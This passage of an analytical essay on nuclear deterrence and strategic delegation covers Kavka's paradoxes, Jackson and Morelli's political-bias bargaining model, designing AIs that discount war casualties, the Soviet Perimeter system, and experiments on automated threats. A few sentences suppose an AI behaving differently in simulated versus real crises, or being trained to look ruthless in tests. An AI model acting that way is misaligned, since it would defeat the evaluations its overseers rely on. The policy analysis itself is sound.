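2. This intention would very likely deter the offense.
3. The offense and the retaliation would each do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offense or less.
4. If the offense occurred anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

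Kavka's example is a superpower whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack by its rival is the threat of retaliation. The superpower is afraid to bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or spies. But it also knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

The first condition excludes cases in which a bluff would work. Kavka thought bluffing would usually be promising, so he expected few real situations to qualify. Bluffing is harder for a poor liar, for a group that has to decide collectively, and for anyone whose opponent knows them well, including an AI whose adversary has a copy of it.

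Kavka argued that in a special deterrent situation it is right to form the intention to retaliate. He assumed that when enormous harm and serious injustice are at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention will probably prevent the offense without hurting anyone. His conclusion conflicts with the common view that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. But an agent can want to have a deterrent intention without wanting to carry it out, because the intention is meant to prevent the offense that would trigger retaliation.

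The agent may still be unable to form the intention to retaliate. When the moral reasons against retaliating are conclusive, a good agent treats them as conclusive, and it would be irrational if it were still disposed to retaliate. A vengeful person could easily form the intention, but Kavka describes a rational and good person as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", unable to form it.

The remaining option is for the agent to change itself. Kavka suggested that it could start a process, such as a program of reeducation, that would make it care more about retribution than about innocent lives. He compared this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrolls at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. If this is the only way to prevent the catastrophe, the agent ought to try to corrupt itself. By the same argument, an agent already corrupt enough to deter an attack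 ought not to reform. Kavka found these conclusions hard to accept but saw no satisfactory way to avoid them.

Kavka was discussing people and nations, but his argument would also allow a designer to build an AI that cares less about the costs of war in a special deterrent situation, and would give the designer a reason not to restore that concern later. Building such an AI would no longer be permissible if a bluff, a defensive system or some other step could prevent the attack.

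### Can retaliation itself be rational?

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1984 that carrying out a threat to retaliate could be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs his argument. If intending to retaliate is the best way to prevent an attack, a rational agent should intend to retaliate. But a rational agent cannot intend to do something irrational. The retaliation must therefore be rational too, even though it does great harm and achieves nothing.

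If this argument worked, nobody would need to build an agent that cares less. A caring agent could keep all its concern for B's people and still bomb them, because it follows its policies and had adopted one of retaliating. The designer would only have to make sure it carried out its threats.

Mark Vorobej objected that the best policy changes once the attack has happened. Before the attack, a policy of retaliating may prevent harm, but afterward retaliating can only add to the harm. An agent that always follows the best policy available would therefore drop the policy after an attack, and if the agent could foresee this, it could not have sincerely intended to retaliate. MacIntosh agreed, and could find no good reason to let the earlier policy govern the later choice. Retaliation is not rational just because it would be useful if it were. Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculations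 made sense only if some prior commitment ensured that the threats would be carried out. The commitment would then make the threat credible, as in Schelling's examples, and the agent would not have to find retaliation rational after the attack.

Gauthier later withdrew his argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. He imagined two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The one whose crop ripens first promises to help his neighbor later if his neighbor helps him now. After getting this help, he would rather not return it, but he is still better off keeping his word than if he had harvested alone, so he can make the promise sincerely.

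The test gives a more surprising answer in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you miserably ill for a day. You will have the money before you have to drink anything. Kavka thought that drinking the toxin could not be rational, which makes it hard to form the intention and win the money. Gauthier held that you should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

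A threat that fails does not pass this test. Suppose the farmer threatens to stop maintaining a lane he shares with his neighbor unless the neighbor keeps helping, and the neighbor stops helping anyway. If the farmer carries out his threat, the lane is ruined and he is worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained the lane alone. Gauthier allowed that a general policy of making threats could still be rational if the gains from its successes outweighed the losses from its failures. A firm might do well overall by punishing competitors who cut prices, even if the punishment sometimes costs it more than it gains.

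Suppose such a policy gains an agent 1 in each of 20 disputes and fails in one more, where the agent loses 5 by carrying out the threat. The agent is still 15 ahead, so it can rationally carry out the threat, but it could not if it would lose 1,000. Gauthier called threats that would bring utter disaster on their maker apocalyptic, and concluded that a rational agent cannot knowingly and sincerely make one. A caring agent would have to rule out more threats than an uncaring one, because it adds the adversary's losses to its own whenever a threat fails. If its own loss were 5, it could no longer justify the policy if it counted the adversary's losses as more than 15.

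### Can a good agent hold a bad intention?

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) accepted that it could, without contradiction, be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out, because forming an intention and launching missiles are different acts. If nuclear deterrence really fitted Kavka's description, he argued, the officers in the missile fields would be protecting their country in the best way possible while standing ready to commit a massacre. Lewis called such a person "a strange mixture of good and evil" and saw no need for an overall verdict.

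In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) gave a stronger defense of people who threaten retaliation, denying that the intention to retaliate has to be a sign of irrationality or corruption. He pointed out that a glass is still fragile even if it would not break in some highly unusual conditions, and argued that an agent can likewise be rational even if it would act irrationally in a situation that it does everything to avoid. He also imagined that Smith would become psychotic if her enemies harmed her in a particular way, with disastrous consequences for them. They know this and leave her alone. Smith could have the condition treated but chooses to keep it, which Kroon thought perfectly rational. But he conceded that Smith does not intend to act as she would during the psychosis, so her case differs from that of a leader who intends to retaliate.

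A designer could build something like Smith's condition into an AI, as a disposition that would take over after an attack and override its usual concern about the costs of war. An adversary would have as much reason to fear this disposition as an intention to retaliate. That does not settle whether the disposition would be worth the risk, and Lewis gave a reason to think that a nuclear superpower would not need it.

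Lewis argued that a president whose country had suffered a nuclear attack would not know whether retaliation was useless, because he would have only rough information about where the bombs had fallen, how many people were still alive and how many weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might achieve nothing, or it might destroy missiles that would otherwise kill the survivors. Lewis concluded that the president and his officers could intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, retaliation would be right. Even a limited strike against missile sites would do terrible damage, and an enemy could not be sure that it would stay limited. In his view, this "provides deterrence galore". He thought an additional intention to massacre people for no purpose would only create needless danger, and he wanted anyone who had it removed from their post at once.

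If deterrence required an agent that cared less about the harm war does, Lewis's argument would therefore allow a designer to build one, but he denied that American nuclear deterrence required this. An AI that counted deaths on both sides could still have good reason to destroy missiles aimed at its own people. But Lewis was writing about a country with an enormous arsenal. A limited response is a much less frightening prospect from a state with few weapons, or in a dispute over a border district that no strike could recover. His argument also relies on uncertainty about how the president would react, and an adversary with a copy of an AI would be less uncertain about how the AI would react.

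### Changing what the agent wants

MacIntosh thought the whole debate rested on the mistaken assumption that the agent's preferences have to stay the same. Before an attack, a caring agent wants as little harm as possible for everyone. In a special deterrent situation, it can best achieve this by changing what it wants. It should come to want as little harm as possible unless an attack occurs, and to want retaliation above everything else if one does. Such an agent can sincerely intend to retaliate, and the adversary has good reason to believe its threat.

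This avoids Vorobej's objection to Gauthier, because after the attack the agent no longer has the desire that would give it a reason to return to its old preferences. Lewis had objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that a newly implanted desire to retaliate would not fit with the agent's other desires, so acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense. MacIntosh answered that the agent has to rearrange all its preferences, not just add one desire, so that none of them outweighs retaliation after an attack.

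MacIntosh compared satisfying a desire by giving it up to making a will. Someone who leaves money to his family wants them to have it after his death, when he will no longer want or enjoy anything. In the same way, an agent's original desire for little harm can be satisfied after the agent has given it up in some cases. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), MacIntosh pointed out that Gauthier's later theory has the odd result that agents who want to reduce the risk of massive harm cannot deter it, because they are so averse to harm.

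MacIntosh's reply provides the most direct support for building an agent that cares less. A person might fail to change his own values, but a designer can try to train the new preferences into an AI from the start. However, the argument only supports the view that the agent should stop caring about the harm of retaliation after an attack, but keep caring about harm at all other times. An agent indifferent to deaths from the beginning would also take the reckless gambles described earlier.

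Like binding oneself, even the limited change must reduce expected harm as the original values count it, and the adversary must know about it. If deterrence then fails, the agent will want retaliation for its own sake. It would still have reason to check that the attack was real, because it cares about harm when there has been no attack. But once it was sure, it would want to retaliate even if it learned that a single officer had launched the missiles against his government's orders. A designer who still cared about that government's people would want to stop the retaliation.

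## Choosing a decision-maker who cares less than you do

A government that dreads war can bargain harder, without changing its own values, by choosing a negotiator who dreads war less. Choosing a negotiator whose preferences differ from one's own in order to get better terms is called strategic delegation. The negotiator could be a general who wants glory or an AI that gives casualties little weight. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) works out when a country's citizens gain from choosing such a negotiator and when they get a war instead.

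### What political bias does

In their model, countries A and B have wealth w_A and w_B. If they fight, A wins with probability p, war destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. Everyone knows these numbers and how both leaders weigh them, so no war in the model results from misjudgment.

Suppose A's leader owns 2 percent of his country's wealth but would keep 6 percent of anything it won in a war. His political bias is 6/2, or 3. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased, because he weighs gains against losses the way the whole country does. Money also represents other things a leader might get out of a war, such as power or recognition. The bias can be below 1, for instance when a democratic leader expects to lose office if his country is defeated.

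Writing β_A for the bias of A's leader, he prefers war to leaving things as they are if

β_A · p · G · w_B > [C + (1 − p) · G] · w_A

The left side is A's expected spoils multiplied by the bias, and the right side is A's expected losses, both from destruction and to B if B wins. Only the ratio of the leader's two shares matters, so a dictator who owns half the country and would keep half the spoils is as cautious as an ordinary citizen. Dividing both sides by β_A shows that a bias of 3 has the same effect as counting every loss at a third of its weight. A designer could therefore give an AI a bias of 3 without making it greedy or ambitious.

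Even an unbiased leader may want war if his country has little to lose. Suppose A has wealth of 60 and B has 100, and each is equally likely to win. War destroys 10% of each country's wealth (C = 0.1), and the winner takes 40% of the loser's (G = 0.4). A expects to win 20 and lose 18, so it would attack. B expects a net loss of 18 and would pay up to that much to avoid war, while A would accept as little as 2. The difference of 16 is the total wealth that war would destroy.

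Jackson and Morelli proved that two unbiased countries never fight if they can make transfers and commit to keeping the peace afterward. At most one of them wants a war, and the other can always afford to buy it off because peace saves what the war would have destroyed. Jackson and Morelli offered this as an explanation of why democracies so rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased than dictators.

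Bias removes the guarantee. If A's leader wants war and B's leader does not, a payment can keep the peace only if

C/G ≥ (1 − p)(β_A · β_B − 1)/(1 + β_A · w_B/w_A)

The right side is zero or negative whenever the two biases multiply to 1 or less. A leader with a bias of 3 will therefore never end up at war with a leader whose bias is 1/3, who counts losses at three times their weight. One leader's concern about losses can make up for the other's lack of it, at the expense of the concerned leader's country.

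All this assumes that A keeps its word after B has paid. If A cannot commit to peace, a payment may strengthen it without preventing an attack. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which each country has 100, C and G are both 0.1, B's leader is unbiased and A's has a bias of 4. B would pay up to 10 for peace. If receiving 10 raised A's chance of victory from one-half to three-quarters, A would take the money and attack anyway. A payment of 8 that barely changed the odds would satisfy it. They cite the Munich Agreement of 1938 as a notable case in which concessions failed to secure peace. An uncaring agent that others do not trust to honor a bargain can still collect payments, but in fewer cases and sometimes in smaller amounts.

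### Why citizens might want a biased leader

Jackson and Morelli then asked which bias an ordinary citizen, who is unbiased, would want the country's leader to have. In their main example, each country starts with 100. A war costs each country 10 (C = 0.1) and gives it an even chance of winning or losing 40 (G = 0.4), so each expects to end up with 90.

Each leader expects war to bring gains of 20 and losses of 30, and he multiplies the gains by his bias. If no payment is possible, he attacks only if his bias is above 1.5. If payments are possible, an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to prevent a war. A leader with a bias of 3 values the gains at 60, so he needs a payment worth 30 to him to stay at peace. He triples payments too, so 10 is enough. When two leaders with a bias of 3 face each other, both want to fight and no payment can satisfy both.

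| Leaders' biases | A's citizens | B's citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A's 3, B's 1 | 110 | 90 |
| Both 3 | 90 | 90 |

A's citizens gain 10 by choosing a leader who discounts their losses, provided that B's citizens have not done the same. Jackson and Morelli liken this to the game of Hawk and Dove, in which aggression is worthwhile only against an opponent who is not aggressive. In the usual version the dove is better off giving way than fighting, but here the country that pays ends up with 90, the same as it could expect from a war. Its citizens therefore lose nothing on average by choosing a biased leader too, and a little resentment would be reason enough to do it.

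A bias of 3 is also the most that A can use. Its leader needs a payment of 20 − 30/β_A, which rises with the bias and reaches 10 when the bias is 3, and an unbiased B will never pay more than 10.

| Bias of A's leader | Weight on losses | Payment he needs | A's citizens | B's citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 | 105 | 95 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 10 | 110 | 90 |
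| 4 | 1/4 | 12.5, which B refuses | 90 | 90 |

B can limit what it pays by choosing a slightly biased leader of its own. A leader with a bias of 1.25 will pay no more than 5. If A knows this when it chooses its leader, its best choice is one with a bias of 2, and B's citizens keep 95. But if A has already installed a leader with a bias of 3, B's choice of a leader with a bias of 1.25 leads to war.

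In general, as long as each side has some chance of winning, there is at least one pair of biases that keeps the peace and that neither country would want to change on its own. In every such pair, both biases are at least 1 and at least one is above 1. When the costs of war are low enough relative to what each side might win, there are also pairs that lead to war, in which each country picks an extreme leader only because it expects the other to do so. Jackson and Morelli found these less plausible, because an extreme bias helps a country only if the other picks a leader who overweights losses, which no country has a reason to do.

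The country that chooses its leader first gets the outcome it likes best, so each country has a reason to go first. If A goes first, it picks a leader with a bias of 3, B answers with one whose bias is at most 1, and B pays 10.

### What an AI's values would do in this example

The weight b in the earlier model applied only to the costs of fighting, whereas political bias also discounts the wealth that an enemy would seize. Suppose A's AI ignores all the destruction but counts captured and lost wealth at full value. It expects 100 from a war and already has 100, so it will not pay for peace, but B does not have to pay it either. It behaves like a leader with a bias of 1.5. Ignoring the destruction would thus protect A from extortion. But to extort something from B under these rules, the AI would also have to care less about losing A's wealth or put extra value on B's.

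Now suppose that A's AI is a cost-internalizing agent that adds the 10 a war would cost B to the 10 it would cost A. It values war at 80 and will pay up to 20 to avoid it. If B can see this, it can install a leader with a bias of 6, who needs 15 to keep the peace. A's citizens are left with 85, which is less than the 90 they could expect from fighting. An AI that counted only their losses would have refused to pay 15, so B would have had no reason to install a leader who demanded it. Jackson and Morelli note that citizens can generally only lose by having a leader with a bias below 1.

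A biased leader has no advantage when neither side can make transfers. The only decision left is whether to fight, and an unbiased leader makes it as the citizens would. With a bias of 3, A's leader would start a war that leaves his citizens with 90 instead of 100. So the argument for delegating to an agent that cares less depends on the adversary having something to hand over, and governments can usually find something. Jackson and Morelli count territory, trade concessions and the replacement of a minister as transfers, and they mention the iron and logistical support Sweden gave Hitler in the Second World War.

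The model also leaves out retaliation. Each leader attacks if he prefers war to peace, and the attacker's costs of war are the same whoever leads the victim. Choosing a biased leader in A therefore does not discourage B from attacking. The model supports choosing an uncaring agent to make or refuse demands, but not to deter an attack by threatening revenge.

### How a profitable bias leads to war

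A country that chooses its leader first can pick exactly the bias that gets the largest payment without a war, but only if it knows what the stakes will be when that leader bargains. Jackson and Morelli relaxed this assumption in another example. The winner of a war will take either 0.4 or 0.6 of the loser's wealth, and A must choose its leader before anyone knows which.

An unbiased B will pay up to 10 in either case. If the share turns out to be 0.6, a leader with a bias of 2 needs exactly 10, but one with a bias of 3 needs nearly 17, so he fights. If it turns out to be 0.4, the leader with a bias of 2 settles for 5, while the one with a bias of 3 gets 10. A's citizens therefore choose between these results:

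| Bias of A's leader | Winner takes 0.4 | Winner takes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 90 |

Country A does better with the more aggressive leader when the chance of the smaller spoils is above 80 percent. At 90 percent, A's citizens get 108 on average under him and 105.5 under the less aggressive candidate. They choose him knowing that one time in ten he will start a war that leaves both countries at 90. Jackson and Morelli concluded that transfers and enforceable treaties can indirectly cause wars, because they give countries a reason to pick biased leaders.

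A designer who cannot set an AI's values precisely faces a similar gamble. If A wants a bias of 3 and training produces 3.2, the AI will not accept less than about 10.6. B will not pay more than 10, so they go to war and A's citizens get 90 instead of 110. Aiming for 2.5 would be safer. The AI would collect 8, and the bias could come out a fifth higher than intended before it led to war. People who train an AI to care less about losses would need to know how much less it cares, and making the bias too high does far more harm than making it too low.

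Long-serving leaders add another source of error, because circumstances change after a country chooses them. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends Jackson and Morelli's model to this case. In the extended model, a country that can choose its leader always picks one biased toward war, and war sometimes breaks out only after a long delay. If power is uneven, the country might pick an aggressive leader who eventually takes it into war. The paper suggests that badly disadvantaged rebel groups might choose such leaders to bargain with a government.

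Private information makes bias more dangerous as well. According to *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, a settlement is certain to prevent war only if the disputed good is large enough to satisfy the most determined type of leader on both sides at once. Suppose the most determined leader in each country expects a 55 percent chance of winning, and a war costs each side a tenth of the good. If both leaders feel that cost in full, each needs 45 percent of the good, for a total of 90 percent. If they feel almost none of it, each needs nearly 55 percent, for a total of nearly 110 percent, so no division is certain to prevent war.

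### The same idea in business, and the problem of secret contracts

Economists had studied delegation in markets before Jackson and Morelli applied it to war. The best-known model comes from Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), in which the owners of competing firms decide how to pay their managers. Suppose two firms sell the same good, and its price starts at 30 above cost and falls by 1 for every unit they sell. If both managers maximize profit, each firm sells 10 units and earns 100. If one owner pays his manager so that each sale seems worth an extra 6, that firm sells 14 units and earns 112, while its rival cuts back to 8 and earns 64. If both owners do this, each firm earns 72.

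A firm that faces an aggressive manager earns 72 if it also hires one, and 64 if it doesn't. Both owners therefore choose aggressive managers and end up poorer than if neither had, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the war example, by contrast, a country facing a biased leader gained nothing by choosing a biased leader of its own.

Stephen Jones combined delegation with bargaining in *Have Your Lawyer Call My Lawyer* (1989). Jackson and Morelli point out that the choice of agents in his model doesn't change what the parties get if talks fail or which agreements are possible. A leader's bias changes both, because it determines what war is worth to him and which payments he will accept.

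*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that an agent with irreversible instructions can commit a player to a strategy, but as with Schelling's other commitments, the other side has to know about it. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concluded that a contract the other side cannot observe could not commit anyone if everyone knows that the principal could write a contract that makes the agent act just as the principal would want, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

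The war example shows why. Suppose A says that its leader has a bias of 3, but B cannot check. B has to choose a payment without knowing the leader's real bias, so A's secret choice cannot affect the amount. If B is going to pay 10, an unbiased leader will accept it just as readily. If B is going to pay nothing, a leader with a bias of 3 will start a war that costs A's citizens 10, while an unbiased one will keep the peace. A's citizens can therefore only lose by secretly choosing the biased leader. B can work this out, so it pays nothing.

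Katz also thought that his conditions would typically not hold in practice. Principals write contract terms for ordinary reasons, such as getting an agent to work hard or sharing risk with him. Those terms can make the agent more aggressive toward outsiders as a side effect, and outsiders may believe the terms are real because the principal had good reason to write them anyway.

### What happens when people delegate

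Experiments show that a delegate can improve a principal's terms for reasons other than commitment. *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy 2001) used the final-offer game (also called the ultimatum game). Some proposers made their offers through a delegate and could set the delegate's pay for each possible offer. The proposers' share rose, whether using a delegate was required or optional. The delegate did not commit the proposer to anything new, since offers in this game are already final.

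*Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) suggested two explanations. Responders may accept a tough offer more easily from a third party than from the person who profits. They may also hesitate to reject it because that would punish the delegate too. A proposer therefore benefits from rewarding the delegate for tough offers. Neither explanation applies easily to an AI. A government might try to blame its machine for a harsh demand, but nobody will accept the demand to avoid punishing the machine.

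Responders did worse when they used a delegate whom the proposer could not observe, because others expected the delegate to accept tough offers more readily. This fits Katz's warning and goes a little further, since the hidden delegate hurt the responder instead of making no difference. A state that lets an AI answer ultimatums and keeps the AI's values secret could invite harsher demands if adversaries assume the AI will accept small losses.

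Agents can also make deals harder to reach. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an experiment by Schotter, Zheng and Snyder in which 6 percent of face-to-face negotiations failed, compared with about 15 percent when a principal could instruct an agent once beforehand. Paying agents a fixed fee rather than a commission made little difference. Principals who paid a fixed fee set tighter limits on the price, and those limits were the main cause of failed talks. An AI with rigid instructions could fail in the same way even if it gave full weight to the costs of war.

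Agents in the 2022 experiment had no stake in the outcome, but they still adjusted their offers to what the proposers wanted. Proposers suggested giving away about half the money on average, whether or not their suggestion bound the agent, and there was no sign that using an intermediary made them more selfish. So adding an intermediary does not by itself produce tougher offers. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, by contrast, proposers could pay their agents to make tougher offers.

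An agent who has no stake may even be more generous to the other side than the person he represents. In *Delegated Trust*, Fershtman gave one student 100 points and let him send any number of them to a second student. The experimenter tripled the points sent, and the second student chose how much to return. Second students who made this choice themselves returned 25 percent on average, while neutral agents who chose for them, for a fixed fee, returned 56 percent. The first student finished with 148.5 points on average when a neutral agent decided, compared with 98 when the second student did. The groups had only 10 and 15 observations, but a difference that large in the first student's earnings is unlikely to be chance. Agents described as working for the second student returned less than neutral agents, but still more than second students who decided for themselves.

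These agents had no reason to care about the second student's money, so they gave it away. Similarly, an AI that gave little weight to war deaths but also little to its country's share of the territory might concede the territory at the first request. To bargain hard, it has to be indifferent to the losses but still want the gains.

Experiments also disagree about whether principals choose aggressive agents when theory recommends it. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) let the owners of two competing firms pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Owners rarely chose the bonus, and they were right not to, because when only one manager had a bonus, the managers did not behave as the theory predicted and the owner did not get the expected gain. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, did find principals choosing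 competitive incentives in games where a player's best response to aggression is to back off. A crisis resembles those games only if the adversary does back off, so a government that lets an uncaring AI handle its demands is relying on the adversary to weigh its interests rather than take offense.

### What an adversary would have to see

In Jackson and Morelli's model, each country sees how biased the other's leader is before it decides what to pay. Human leaders reveal some of their bias through speeches, careers and past crises, and a country cannot secretly replace its president. With an AI, an adversary would have more to check, and the owner could change more without anyone noticing.

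The strongest evidence would be a copy of the system's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, because B could then test offers on the system in simulated crises. Training records would be weaker evidence, since a system does not always learn what its trainers meant to teach. Test results published by A would be weaker still, because A could select the most frightening ones or train the system to look ruthless in tests. Even B's simulations would leave some doubt about how the system would act in a real crisis, especially if it could tell a real crisis from a simulated one.

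B would then have to check that this copy matched the system in charge. The same model can behave differently under different instructions, so B would need to see the instructions too. B would also want to know whether an official could overrule the AI, because A's citizens would want the official to do so whenever the AI was about to start a war that would leave them worse off.

Suppose A has installed an AI with a bias of 3, the winner's share turns out to be 0.6, and the AI is about to refuse B's offer of 10 and go to war. If A's government first replaces it with an AI whose bias is 2, the new AI will accept the 10, and A's citizens will have 110 instead of the 90 they could expect from war. If B had offered nothing, the government would do best to install an unbiased AI and keep the peace at 100. B can foresee this, and if B expects A to replace the AI whenever B refuses to pay, B has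 no reason to pay.

People lie about who is making a decision when nobody can check. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers in an ultimatum game could let a third party choose the offer and could tell the responder whether they had done so. A significant number chose the offer themselves but said they had delegated the choice.

A government could try to rule out a swap by putting the hardware under joint guard, or by giving the adversary's inspectors a way to check which system was running. Either step would reveal a great deal to the adversary about the machine that decides on war, perhaps including how to deceive or disable it. Having to retrain and test a replacement would make a swap somewhat harder in a short crisis, but not if A kept a more cautious version in reserve. A government with many employees might avoid a swap for fear of leaks. None of these obstacles would stop a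 government from keeping the same AI and telling it to accept the offer.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative and honest. It also notes that how developers make AI systems interpretable can greatly affect what people expect of them. In a crisis, better interpretability would help an adversary tell whether an AI is really indifferent to the costs of war or is bluffing.

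Katz's exception suggests that an adversary might find unintended indifference easier to believe. Suppose A's only system fast enough to manage its air defenses also gives too little weight to casualties, and A's engineers have publicly tried and failed to correct this. B would not have to wonder whether A was secretly using a gentler system, because A would have installed one if it could. The defect would strengthen A's demands, but A could not adjust the system's indifference to get the largest concession B would make, and it would have no gentler system to put in charge if B refused.

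## Are threats more credible when a machine or a remote weapon stands behind them?

A government that doubts it would carry out its own threat could program a computer to do so as soon as an adversary crosses a set line, instead of finding a negotiator who cares less about war. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether this makes nuclear threats more convincing. A computer would launch even if the result were ruinous, unless someone had programmed it to take the ruin into account. The paper quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

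Like Schelling's burned bridge, the system binds a leader only if he has switched it on and cannot override it, and an adversary may doubt both.

### Perimeter

The nearest historical case is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, described its origins to Daily Kos (2009). In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet political leadership a target in an American nuclear strike. Senior Pentagon officials said Washington leaked that part on purpose. NATO was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Soviet leaders worried that they would die before they could order retaliation.

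A leader warned of an attack could switch Perimeter on and leave the decision to launch to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow. The officers had to check that the system was on, that they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military command, and that seismic and other sensors showed nuclear strikes. If all three conditions held, they had the authority to launch command rockets, which would set off the larger missiles. The journalist Nicholas Thompson said in an interview published by KPBS (2009) that the system would shut itself off if it could still reach the Defense Ministry.

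The sensors therefore determined who had the authority to launch, and a human officer decided whether to use it. The Soviets also drew up plans for a version without the officers, but Hoffman said they dropped it because they thought leaving the decision to computers was too risky. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the military ever deployed an automatic trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains a Pentagon contractor's interviews with them. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several others said that the military had deployed one, for use only in a crisis. Hoffman, Thompson, and Schwartz and Horowitz all describe a system in which a person makes the final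 decision.

That person had the same problem as the president in Lewis's argument. With Moscow gone, launching might achieve nothing, and an officer might refuse. But a person can catch a machine's mistake. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. RAND lists a false indication from Dead Hand of an attack as one of three ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently.

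We cannot learn from Perimeter whether automation makes a threat more credible, because the Soviets kept it secret until after the Cold War. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it came into service, was not told about it. Hoffman considers the secrecy a dangerous mistake, and so did Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications expert who worked on the system. An attacker would have had less reason to try to kill the Soviet leadership if they had known that doing so would not prevent retaliation.

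Thompson offered several explanations for why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. Soviet officials were secretive by habit and did not even tell their own arms negotiators. If the Americans had known about the system, they might have found a way to disable or trick it. He also argued that its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. Without it, a leader who saw what might be either an American strike or a flock of geese had about ten minutes to decide whether to launch. With Perimeter on, he could wait, because retaliation would still be possible if he died. Thompson thought that, on balance, the system made the world safer.

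According to Thompson, a leader who dreads an unnecessary war has reason to want such a system even if no adversary ever knows about it. The United States got much the same protection by keeping a command post in the air around the clock, and it told the Soviets about the aircraft to deter them.

### Three experiments on automated threats

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain how they would respond to one. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

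In the first study, one group read that Putin would make the final decision. The other read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group also learned that Russia had turned on the automated system. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and rated their support for British forces helping to cross it.

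In the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might allow an override. They used this milder wording again in the third study, with members of Parliament. So few MPs were available that each one saw both versions, in random order.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 MPs |
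| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Fear of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

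In Study 1, 20 percent of participants who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide. Still, 42 to 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version they read. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to NATO's duty to defend Estonia and to some participants' suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

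A 12-point rise in the estimated danger should change only some people's minds. Someone whose estimate rises from 45 to 57 percent will switch to opposing intervention only if their critical risk lies between those figures. Anyone who would defend Estonia at a risk of 70 percent will still want to, and anyone who would accept only 20 percent already opposed intervening.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Study 1 found no significant effect on any of these. Nearly everyone already felt threatened by Russia's nuclear threats, so automation could add little to their alarm. A government that adopted automation would therefore provoke less additional public hostility than Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted.

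### What moved the MPs?

The theory predicts that automation makes a threat more believable, which in turn makes people more willing to back down. The public's answers in Study 1 fit both steps. In Study 2, people believed the automated threat more but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not believe the threat more. So there is fairly good evidence that automation can make the public take a threat more seriously, but the MPs' behavior needs another explanation.

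Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their risk estimates for the machine, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer in a crisis. That uncertainty would not affect someone who simply weighs outcomes by their probability. If such a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 19 or 59 percent, they should act as if it were 39 percent. The explanation works only if the MPs also disliked not knowing the odds, as many people do. Another suggestion is that an MP might find it politically easier to defend giving way to an unprecedented machine than to one more threat from Putin.

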